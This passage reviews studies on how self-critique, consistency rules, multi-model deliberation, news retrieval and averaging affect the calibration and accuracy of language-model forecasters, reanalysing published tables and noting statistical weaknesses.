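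The researchers compared six versions of the procedure, all with the same data. In the first, the model made one forecast without revising it. In the second, it reflected freely on its forecast, and in the third it first answered five set questions, such as how recent the evidence was and what the best counter-argument would be. In the other three, the model also chose from a list of types of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources or outdated evidence. Depending on the version, it then compared the sources whatever type it had chosen, followed an instruction for a randomly selected type, or followed the instruction for the type it had chosen.

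Nemkova and Indukuri's main score is F1, which combines the share of escalations that the model caught with the share of its alarms that were right. The two parts are more informative separately, and both can be calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Escalations caught (of 65) | Alarms raised | Alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 25 | 115 | 22% | 0.278 |
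| Free reflection | 33 | 157 | 21% | 0.297 |
| Reflection with five questions | 33 | 158 | 21% | 0.296 |
| Type named, same response every time | 33 | 152 | 22% | 0.304 |
| Response for a random type | 38 | 160 | 24% | 0.338 |
| Response matched to the type | 44 | 167 | 26% | 0.379 |

With free reflection, the model caught eight more escalations by predicting escalation in about 42 more cases. Those predictions were right 21% of the time, the same as picking cases at random. Reflection made the model more likely to predict escalation but no better at identifying the cases where it would happen. The pattern was stronger for GPT-4o, which caught one escalation with a single forecast and 23 after reflection, but only about 22% of its escalation predictions after reflection were right. Predicting escalation in all 310 cases would have given an F1 of 0.347, higher than every Llama version except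 the last.

Matching the response to the diagnosis may have helped, since 26% of those alarms were right. But this version's differences from the two closest to it were not statistically significant, and its advantage disappeared on 300 cases from 12 other countries.

Reflection also lowered the model's stated confidence, by nearly the same amount on correct "yes" forecasts as on correct "no" forecasts. Nemkova and Indukuri call this hedging. If the first forecasts were overconfident, a general reduction could still have improved calibration, but we can't tell from the study whether it did, because the Brier scores were calculated only after Platt scaling. Platt scaling corrects the stated confidence with a formula fitted to the outcomes, which removes most of the differences in calibration.

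After the correction, all six versions had a Brier score of 0.165 or 0.166. A constant forecast of 21% would also score 0.166, so the corrected forecasts contained almost no information about which conflicts would escalate. One possible reason is that the model stated its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes", as most models seem to have done at least some of the time in KalshiBench. If so, a formula applied to that number alone could not distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no".

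### Asking a model to examine its reasoning

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test of how self-review affects confidence, though it used questions with known answers instead of forecasts. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. A fresh session of the same model then read the reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer. Because the answer did not change, accuracy stayed fixed and any change in ECE came from the confidence alone.

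The study tried three prompts for the second session. A neutral prompt asked the model to consider its uncertainty, given the earlier reasoning and confidence. A more critical prompt told it to look for flaws, and the most critical one did the same but left out the earlier confidence. The study tested three models from early 2025 on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. CALIBER was also tested on GPQA and SimpleQA.

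Self-review improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, most clearly on SimpleQA with the critical prompts. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been the best calibrated of the three overall, more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

The wording of the prompt also affected calibration. On average across the models, the neutral prompt slightly increased ECE and moved more answers into the range above 85%. The critical prompts reduced ECE, except that the most critical one slightly increased it on StrategyQA, where the models were right more often.

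Mei and colleagues conclude that critical review helps models identify flaws in their reasoning, but the same results could have a simpler cause. A model told to find flaws may lower its confidence whether or not it finds any, because the instruction implies that there are some. That would lower the ECE of an overconfident model without helping it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Comparing AUROC before and after review would distinguish the two explanations, but Mei and colleagues measured only calibration error.

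These results may not carry over to forecasting. A reviewer can find a decisive error in a science answer, but even a good 90% forecast leaves a 10% chance that the event won't happen. A reviewer who looks for flaws in that forecast will always find some reasons for doubt, and a model that lowers its probability for each of them will become underconfident.

### Making related forecasts obey the rules of probability

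Some errors can be detected without any judgement. If a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut rates by June and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one forecast is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) used such contradictions to revise forecasts with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It generates a related question, has the model forecast it separately, and adjusts the answers until they satisfy the rule that connects them.

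Suppose the model gives 70% to a question and 40% to the same question in different words. The system converts both forecasts to odds, 2.33 and 0.67, and takes their geometric mean:

√(2.33 × 0.67) = 1.25

Odds of 1.25 correspond to a probability of 55.5%, which replaces both forecasts. This value comes from treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market with logarithmic payoffs. A trader who moved both prices to 55.5% would make the same profit whether or not the event happened, and no other price guarantees as large a profit. In the central bank example, a 60% chance of no cut implies a 40% chance of a cut, so the same method gives revised forecasts of 55.5% for a cut and 44.5% for no cut.

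A third rule concerns evidence. If P is the event and Q is some other event that might affect it, then

P(P) = P(P given Q) × P(Q) + P(P given not Q) × P(not Q)

If a model assigns a 30% probability to Q, and assigns P a probability of 80% if Q is true and 20% if Q is false, its forecast for P should be (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2), or 38%. A direct forecast of 60% would be inconsistent with those three probabilities.

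Paleka and colleagues applied these rules to GPT-4o-mini on questions generated from news articles, where its original Brier score was 0.185. In the first three rows of the table, each further round adjusts the previous round's forecasts again. In the last row, each round adds a new related question.

| Rule enforced | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
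| Two wordings get the same forecast | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Both of these rules | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| Forecasts agree with conditional forecasts | 0.172 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.173 |

The scores improved under two of the rules and worsened under the others, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve forecasts. Making forecasts more consistent with one rule could also make them less consistent with another. Applying the opposite-event rule for four rounds cut the average violation of that rule from 0.036 to 0.004, but violations of a rule about conditional probabilities rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

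Consistency is therefore not enough for good forecasting. Even a model that answers 50% to every question satisfies all the rules in the table. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, probably in part because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Making one model's answers consistent doesn't make it a stronger model. The gain from rewording may also be the usual benefit of averaging two forecasts. The results don't separate calibration from discrimination, so it is unclear which changed.

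### One round of review between models

Reading another model's forecast can give a model information that self-critique and consistency rules cannot. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this on all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Each group of three models contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them.

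In the first round, each model forecast alone and explained its reasoning. In the second, it read and reviewed the other two models' forecasts and explanations, then gave an updated probability after a reminder that it need not change its mind. The group's forecast in each round was the median. Comparing the two medians therefore measures what reading the other forecasts adds beyond combining three independent ones.

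The researchers also varied the background information. Gemini summarised comments from Metaculus into three pieces of information per question. For a question about US jobless claims, one piece gave recent claims figures, another described the wider labour market, and the last covered regional differences and company layoffs. In some groups every model received all three pieces, and in others each model received a different one.

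| Group | Background | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 | −0.008 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 | +0.007 |
| Copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 | +0.001 |

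Review reduced the log loss of groups of different models by about 4% with both shared and divided background, but the reduction was statistically significant only with shared background. The changes varied more with divided background, so a gain of the same size was harder to distinguish from chance. Groups of copies of one model did slightly worse after review, though not significantly. Most of this decline came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by about 0.05 in both conditions, on only 68 questions.

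Schneider and Schramm did not correct for multiple tests. A simple correction for their four main comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125, but the p-values were 0.017 for log loss and 0.014 for the Brier score. They also did not test directly whether mixed groups benefited more than copies. With shared background, the two changes differ by 0.040, and the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.016 if the changes are independent. This difference is somewhat better supported than the improvement in mixed groups alone. With divided background, the difference could easily be due to chance.

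The paper gives conflicting sample sizes for the groups of copies. The methods section describes 606 groups per condition, with all three models answering every question, but another passage says that the researchers divided the questions among the models, which would make 202 groups. The published statistics fit the smaller number, since the average change with shared background, its spread and the t-value of 1.47 are consistent only with a sample of about 202. With 606 independent groups, the same change and spread would have given a p-value of about 0.01, and the paper would have had to report that review significantly harmed copies of one model.

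The calibration curves showed no systematic change after review, and in most conditions they overlapped or crossed the curves from before review. The largest deviation was in copies with shared background, where one group of forecasts near 80% was far from the diagonal after review. The paper gives no ECE values, and with 202 questions in ten bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07, so these curves would not reveal a modest improvement or deterioration in calibration. The lower log loss of the mixed groups could come from better calibration, better discrimination or both.

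Schneider and Schramm expected models to benefit from pooling their separate pieces of background, but the background had no detectable effect on the first-round forecasts. In the mixed groups, log loss was 0.038 lower with full background than with none, with a standard error of 0.039. The test could have missed an effect larger than that of the review, so the background may still have helped. But the result gives no reason to think that shared facts caused the improvement after review.

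Leakage of outcomes into the training data is another possible cause. Schneider and Schramm write that all the models' training data ended before the questions appeared. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that quarter had ended, so their release dates do not rule out training data that included some outcomes. In a mixed group, a model trained on an outcome could pass it on to two models that weren't. Copies of one model would have little to pass on, because they would all have the same training data.

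Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, avoided this problem by collecting forecasts before the events. Three small models from different companies discussed 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup in short chat messages until they agreed on a winner and a probability. Their agreed forecasts had a lower Brier score than the average of their independent ones. Copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, but they were tested only on estimating the number of discs in a jar and judging scientific papers. The 44 results (12 group winners and 32 knockout matches) are too few to tell whether discussion changed calibration.

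### Why copies of one model agree too easily

Copies of a model may fail to help each other because they have the same information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini on 250 Polymarket questions, each with up to 20 documents collected in advance. Its system, InfoDelphi, gives every copy the half of the documents most relevant to the question and divides the rest among them, so that each copy also has some of its own. The copies then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but not their probabilities.

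A simplified model explains the idea. Suppose a share ρ of each copy's error comes from documents that all copies read and the rest from its own documents, with both sources equally noisy and independent. The correlation between two copies' errors is then

ρ² / (ρ² + (1 − ρ)²)

This is 1 when the copies share everything and 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. Real copies stay more correlated than this because they also share a model. The table shows the Brier score of the final average under different arrangements.

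| Documents | What the copies exchange | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 |
| Identical | Arguments and citations only | 0.1649 |
| Partly divided | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| Partly divided | Probabilities only | 0.1687 |
| Partly divided | Arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 |

Copies that had identical documents and saw each other's probabilities did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate, which would score 0.1782. After one round of discussion, their disagreement had fallen by about three-quarters and their errors were almost perfectly correlated. Hiding the probabilities removed nearly all of the disadvantage on these questions. But on 231 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, hiding the probabilities hardly helped (0.2426 against 0.2433), while dividing the documents among the copies improved the score to 0.2212.

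When the copies read different documents, discussion improved the score only slightly, from 0.1698 to 0.1647, and the difference was not significant. Li and colleagues therefore attribute most of the overall gain to the difference in what the copies read.

Discussion did not eliminate overconfidence either. After the last round, copies of the model that had the documents divided among them gave probabilities as extreme as copies that all had the same documents, though they disagreed with each other more. Li and colleagues had to correct the remaining overconfidence with a fixed formula that, among other changes, moves an average forecast above 30% halfway to 30%. The formula improved the Brier score from 0.1647 to 0.1575 on the Polymarket questions used to choose it, and from 0.2212 to 0.2006 on FutureX, where they applied it unchanged.

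Copies of a model can converge even when all they see of each other is a single number, the group's current combined forecast. In one FutureSim experiment, Goel and colleagues gave three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 only this information about each other, and told them in the prompt that scoring would reward forecasts that were informative and different from the group's. Their forecasts still converged, while those of copies running alone drifted apart. Performance was similar in both cases, so the agreement was not a sign of better forecasts.

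### When an agent relies on its own earlier notes

An agent that works on a question for weeks reviews its own drafts even without being asked, because it rereads its notes. In FutureSim's three-month replay of the news, Goel and colleagues saw agents from several developers treat explanations and lessons in their earlier notes as established facts, and then make overconfident errors. The researchers observed this by reading the agents' records, and do not report how often it happened or how much it worsened the forecasts.

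In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues measured how strongly agents hold on to earlier forecasts by starting every agent with the first forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on these forecasts by similar amounts. But by the end of the three months, no agent had reached a skill score of zero, the score for making no forecasts. GPT 5.5 had a positive score when it started from its own forecasts. The agents saw their negative scores as questions resolved, which gave them clear evidence that the inherited forecasts were poor.

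Removing the notes that served as memory made all three models that Goel and colleagues tested this way do worse. Notes sometimes protected calibration when a search returned only weak or old evidence. In those cases, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier probability, while agents without them reasoned from scratch and moved too far towards a plausible but unsupported story.

A model's notes on its past forecasts may be most useful when they record what happened. The *Reflexion* method has a model write lessons from its past attempts and their results. *ForecastCompass* (2026) reports a test on FutureX in which the model also studied a second analysis of each past question, written after the answer was known. The average ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.211 and the Brier score from 0.203 to 0.198. Both changes are small, and the model used outcomes as well as self-criticism, so the test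 doesn't show that a model can calibrate itself by rereading its work.

Agents that keep searching while they revise can also grow more confident without becoming more accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks how two versions of one agent, trained with different reinforcement learning methods, changed their forecasts during research. On 229 ForecastBench questions, one version's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecasts. The other's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. That worsening is small enough to be chance, but a calibrated forecaster's score should improve when its confidence rises by five points.

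## Searching for news before forecasting

Searching for news, also called retrieval, lets a model read about events that happened after its training ended. Before a central bank meeting, for example, it could find last week's inflation figure and a recent speech by the bank's governor. A model can't get such facts by criticising its own draft, and other models can share only what they already know. These facts should improve discrimination, but calibration could still get worse if the model gives each article too much weight.

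### The steps of a news search

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system whose steps many later forecasters follow. A language model first writes search queries, some from the question itself and some from sub-questions. For an election, the sub-questions lead to searches about campaign finances and the economy as well as polls. The system sends the queries to news services that can limit results by date. GPT-3.5 then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the low-scoring articles and summarises the rest. Language models then read the best summaries, reason in writing and give several forecasts, which the system combines into one.

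Every step can distort the final probability. Queries about an event mostly find stories that suggest it might happen, since newspapers rarely report that nothing is planned. A search limited by date can still leak the outcome, and it often returns the same report from many outlets. The relevance filter checks whether an article is on topic, not whether it is reliable. A summary can turn "may" into "will". The forecasting model then adjusts the probability based on this material, usually without calculating how large the adjustment should be.

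Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models without news on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms. Most had Brier scores of about 0.25 or worse, and the best, a preview version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. Their full system, which searched for news, scored 0.179, and the combined forecasts of the platforms' users scored 0.149. News alone does not account for the gain of 0.029, because the system also had better prompts, combined several forecasts, and included a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning that led to better forecasts than the crowd's. More recent experiments isolate the effect of search better by giving the same models the same questions with and without it.

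### The same models with and without search

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, most with more than two possible outcomes. Each model forecast each event four times on each of at least three dates. Without tools, the models answered in a single step. With tools, they could run calculations and search 18.8 million news articles, limited to those dated no later than the forecast. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table shows seven of the models.

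| Forecaster | Brier, no tools | Brier, tools | Accuracy, no tools | Accuracy, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 43.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 40.3% | 52.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.773 | 0.637 | 36.3% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.882 | 0.695 | 30.8% | 43.5% |
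| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 32.4% | 42.0% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | – | 22.9% | – |
| Market price | 0.498 | – | 64.5% | – |

Tools improved the Brier score and accuracy of all 12 models. The main results do not include ECE, but the Brier scores without tools give some evidence about calibration. As with FutureSim's score, a calibrated forecaster who gives the outcomes probabilities pₖ has an expected score of 1 − Σ pₖ², which is never worse than the score for giving every outcome the same probability. Without tools, the last four models in the table scored worse than that equal-probability forecast, although Kimi's margin is negligible. The outcome they rated most likely was right more often than a random pick would be, so they had some useful knowledge but put too much probability on wrong outcomes. Part of their shortfall could come from the scoring, which treats an inexactly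 copied outcome name as a wrong answer.

With tools, all 12 models beat a forecast that gives every outcome the same probability. This suggests that research reduced the worst overconfidence, though a model can beat that forecast and still be poorly calibrated.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more extreme case from live yes-or-no markets, with the market prices hidden. The system's Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is at most 0.25, so the version without search was almost certainly badly miscalibrated.

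Forecast-Dojo favours search because Ye and colleagues kept only events for which the archive contained enough evidence for an informed forecast. Screening for sufficient evidence and for leaks removed 148 of the remaining 378 evaluation events. The tools also let the models calculate and reason over many more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the news. But the timing of the gains suggests that the news was a main cause. With tools, the average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while without tools it stayed near 0.769. The score improved by 0.071 when the most new evidence appeared between forecast dates, and by only 0.007 when the least did.

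*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) provides direct evidence on calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng gave eight recent models 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, with and without search. Search improved every model's Brier score. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.209 to 0.173 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 0.202 to 0.181 (converted from the paper's 100-point scale). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some political questions, so the models did not all answer exactly the same questions in both settings.

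Search also lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models. Qwen3.6-35B's rose from 0.125 to 0.139, a change small enough to be chance on 287 questions. Its Brier score still improved from 0.247 to 0.233, probably because of better discrimination. With search, GPT-6 Astra's ECE was 0.058, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get by chance on this many questions. Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although the two models had similar Brier scores.

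Leaked outcomes are unlikely to explain these improvements. A search limited to pages archived before the forecast date produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from the full search. Models that read more pages per question gained more, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained relatively little.

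### When more articles push every forecast towards "yes"

Small models can become worse calibrated after reading the news. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested two small models on 500 ForecastBench questions, using a procedure like that of Halawi and colleagues. Only 15% of the events in the questions happened.

| Model and setting | Average forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
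|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 0.183 | 0.707 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 49% | 0.343 | 0.722 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news, cautious prompt and stricter filter | 39% | 0.242 | 0.744 | 0.184 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 0.270 | 0.719 | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, news | 48% | 0.325 | 0.750 | 0.226 |

News raised the AUROC of both models slightly, but only about 75 of the events happened, so these gains could be due to chance. The damage to calibration was much larger. In every row, the ECE is almost exactly the gap between the average forecast and 15%, so the forecasts were too high nearly everywhere on the scale. News moved the average forecast closer to 50%, which shows a stronger bias towards "yes" rather than ordinary overconfidence. For Qwen, the square of this bias rose from about 0.03 to 0.12, which explains most of the increase in its Brier score. Even Qwen's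 best version with news did worse than always forecasting 15%, which would score 0.127.

The average forecast was 20% when no article passed the filter and 46% when three to five did. Likely events may get more coverage, so this difference alone does not show that more articles raised the forecasts. But when Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on the topic to each question, average forecasts rose by another three to seven percentage points. The cautious prompt included instructions for Qwen to consider how often such events happen and to discount speculation. Together with the stricter filter, this prompt removed more than half of the rise caused by news.

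Repeated reports can add to the problem because a model may count one fact several times, as in the earlier example of three reports on one event. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links pieces of evidence into chains leading to the event, discards chains that overlap too much, and combines the rest. Removing this whole stage raised DeepSeek-V3's average ECE on four question sets from 0.105 to 0.132. The test does not separate the effect of discarding overlapping chains from that of the rule for combining them.

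Average ECE on the same four sets was higher with ordinary retrieval than with direct forecasting for GPT-4o-mini (0.266 versus 0.197) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.183 versus 0.163), but lower for Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.167 versus 0.187). Accuracy was between 6 and 13 percentage points lower with retrieval for all three models, so Gemini's forecasts became better calibrated but less accurate.

Hedging can improve a model's Brier score even as its accuracy falls. In *Hindcast* (2026), a replay of past prediction markets, retrieval led Llama-3.1-8B to miss 91 markets it had previously got right and to correct only 64 of its errors. Its Brier score still improved from 0.250 to 0.230, because the model was less confident in its wrong answers. The loss of accuracy is surprising, since Hindcast keeps only markets where Reddit posts strongly supported the side that won, as Wang and colleagues point out.

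Larger models can also become overconfident after searching. *Look It Up* (2025) compares models with and without web search on a non-forecasting test. Search improved overall accuracy, but ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini, because the models' confidence increased more than their accuracy justified. The result may not carry over to forecasts, since a page that seems to answer a factual question may make a model more certain than an article about a future event would.

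### Which questions news helps

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. Each model forecast once from the question alone and once with up to ten news extracts published before the question opened. The table shows the published results averaged over the four models.

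| Type of question | Accuracy, no news | Accuracy, news | Brier, no news | Brier, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0.313 | 0.285 |
| Sport | 52% | 59% | 0.318 | 0.240 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 0.270 | 0.265 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 0.295 | 0.320 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 0.270 | 0.310 |
| All | 63.7% | 62.2% | 0.285 | 0.280 |

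News helped on finance and sport questions and hurt on technology and entertainment questions. Overall it made almost no difference. Added background similarly had no detectable effect in Schneider and Schramm's experiment. Each topic has only 25 questions, so the 14-point fall in accuracy on entertainment amounts to three or four more errors per model.

The Brier scores are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have cost at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for a maximum of

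0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The likely cause is the ambiguity already seen in KalshiBench, since the study's examples contain both readings of the confidence number. Average ECE rose slightly with news, from 0.279 to 0.295, but this ambiguity also affects ECE, and 25 questions are too few to estimate it usefully.

Karkar and Chopra trace some of the new errors to particular articles. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6050 on 13 June. Without news, a model answered "no" and gave "yes" a 34% chance. After it was given articles about record highs and optimistic analysts, it raised this to 54% and wrongly answered "yes". Karkar and Chopra attribute the error to recency bias, meaning that recent headlines outweighed the model's knowledge of longer trends. They also describe the new forecast as overconfident, although 54% is only slightly above even odds.

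A model made a worse error on another question, about whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. It first answered "no" with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to "yes" with 65% confidence, which worsened its Brier score from 0.02 to 0.42. The question required the tariff to be in force by the deadline, but the headlines described only a possibility.

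In a third case, a model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March. It at first correctly took MATS to be an academic programme, but most of the articles the search found were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model changed its answer to "no".

A better search can change which topics benefit. When Wang and colleagues added web pages to the news archive, technology, health and culture gained the most, with the improvement on those topics roughly doubling. Many of these questions are about whether a product, drug approval or film will arrive on schedule, and companies and regulators often publish the deciding facts on their own sites. Wang and colleagues' agents could also search again after a poor result, whereas Karkar and Chopra supplied a fixed set of extracts found with the question's own wording.

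Search still misled these agents on some questions. Wang and colleagues averaged the models' Brier scores on each question and compared the result with 0.25, the score for answering 50%. With search, the average went from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. Seven of those 11 were about finance, even though search helped on finance questions overall. On another 76 questions, the average was worse than 0.25 with or without search.

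In one case, several models relied on a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement. In another, they applied one coin's production schedule to a different coin. Careful reading would have prevented both errors, but it doesn't help when the available sources share a mistake. Finding more of those sources then makes a model more confident in the mistake. For one film, every published box-office forecast was too high, and the models treated the few less optimistic views as a remote possibility.

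### How a forecaster uses the articles it gets

Sarfati and colleagues examined this reliance on sources in the 8B Eternis model, whose stated confidence averaged about 50% while its accuracy was about 37%. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the question set, when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. Articles may be more likely to name the answer when a question is easy, so they may not account for the whole difference.

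These figures also indicate that the model did not lower its confidence enough when the search failed to find the answer. Overall accuracy was 37%, so the articles could have contained the answer to only about one question in eight. Even if the model had been 100% confident on all of those, its average confidence on the rest would have been about 43%, well above its accuracy on them.

Sarfati and colleagues then added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to each of 489 questions. On 81% of them, the model changed its forecast in line with the article and cited it. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions (2.5%). They conclude that the model treats any plausible article as strong evidence, whatever its quality. A user who read the reasoning and checked its citations could usually have found the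 false source.

Removing real articles had a less visible effect. The researchers deleted one article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the model's average stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs on the same prompt. An article can therefore influence a forecast without noticeably changing the explanation. The 23% may be too high, because each average came from only three runs, so some of the shifts could have been random.

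### Why more searching can go with worse forecasts

Qin and Andriushchenko compared three settings on their numerical questions: the question alone, the question with a short background text, and the question with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. They report that background generally improved coverage and interval scores, and that search improved them further, mostly for weaker open models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2.

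Two of the stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, do not fit that pattern. With search, GPT-5.1's 90% ranges contained the true value 74.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% to 78.4% with background text at its three effort levels. Sonnet 4.5's coverage was 68.0% with search and 69.9% to 72.7% with background text. Qin and Andriushchenko do not state the effort level for the search runs, so the comparison is not strictly controlled. But both models had lower coverage with search than with background text at every effort level tested, though the smaller differences could be chance.

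Coverage also fell as the models searched more. Across all models, the ranges contained the true value about 86% of the time after one round of searching and 65% after five. This does not show that extra searching harms calibration, because the models chose when to stop. They probably stopped early when they found a clear answer and kept searching when the question was hard.

Suppose a model stops searching after one round on easy questions and after five on hard ones, and that searching raises coverage from 80% to 86% on the easy questions and from 50% to 65% on the hard ones. The forecasts with the most searching then have the lowest coverage, even though searching helps on both kinds of question. To measure the effect of another round, researchers would have to set the number of rounds themselves or record a forecast after every round on the same question.

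Question difficulty can also make retrieval look more helpful than it is. The system built by Halawi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.175 on questions for which it found at least five relevant articles, slightly better than its overall 0.179. But the human crowd's score improved more on those questions, from 0.149 to 0.142, so they were evidently easier, and the system came no closer to the crowd on them.

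Extra reading can harm forecasts when it adds little new information. In FutureSim, GPT 5.5 grew more confident even after it stopped receiving new articles. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models that read only the latest news item with models that read the whole sequence. Reading the whole sequence did not consistently improve performance, and it often made larger models such as Qwen-7B worse at matching the direction of human forecasters' revisions. The models revised their forecasts in response to small developments when the humans had barely changed theirs.

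Results from Forecast-Dojo also suggest that the amount of new evidence a model finds matters more than the number of searches it runs. Across the 12 models, improvement between the first and last forecast had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the amount of new evidence in a model's notes and 0.31 with its number of searches.

### Learning to search and to state a probability

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to search and forecast on about 2,100 questions cut its calibration error by 30% to 40%. The error fell from 0.099 to 0.065 when the model could see the market price, and from 0.170 to 0.103 when it could neither search nor see a price. At least part of the improvement must therefore have come from learning to state better probabilities rather than from finding better articles.

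This fits the other evidence that search improves discrimination more reliably than calibration. Recent models usually improve on both, but small models can become far worse calibrated because each additional article pushes their forecasts towards "yes". Models of any size are most likely to make confident errors when their sources repeat one another, share a mistake or describe a slightly different event, because finding more of the same coverage will not reveal the problem.

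## Averaging several forecasts and correcting the result

Two runs of the same model on the same question often end with different forecasts, because the output is partly random and each run searches for different things. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives an example from Metaculus. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the Gulf of America, and the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before July 2025. It did not, but five runs of one agent gave an average forecast of 57%. In one run, the agent noticed that the site uses fixed map images, which can take years to change, and forecast 28%. In the other four, it missed this and its forecasts averaged about 64%.

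A developer who can't tell in advance which of several forecasts is right can average them into one, called an ensemble forecast. Averaging reliably improves on the typical Brier score of the separate forecasts, but its effect on calibration depends on why they differ. The average tends to be underconfident if the forecasts rest on separate evidence, while averaging can reduce overconfidence if they differ only by chance.

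### Why averaging improves the Brier score

For several forecasts pᵢ of one event, with average p̄ and outcome o:

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) takes this identity from a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. It can't be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the separate forecasts do on average. The five WorldAtlas runs had an average Brier score of about 0.36 and a disagreement of about 0.04, and the average forecast scored 0.32. That was still worse than the best run, which answered 28% and scored 0.08.

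The identity also shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If the runs vary independently around a common centre with variance v, the expected score of an average of k runs is

Brier(k) = Brier(∞) + v/k

Averaging five runs therefore gives 80% of the possible improvement, and averaging ten gives 90%. More runs cannot reduce Brier(∞), which includes any error that all the runs share.

### When an average is underconfident

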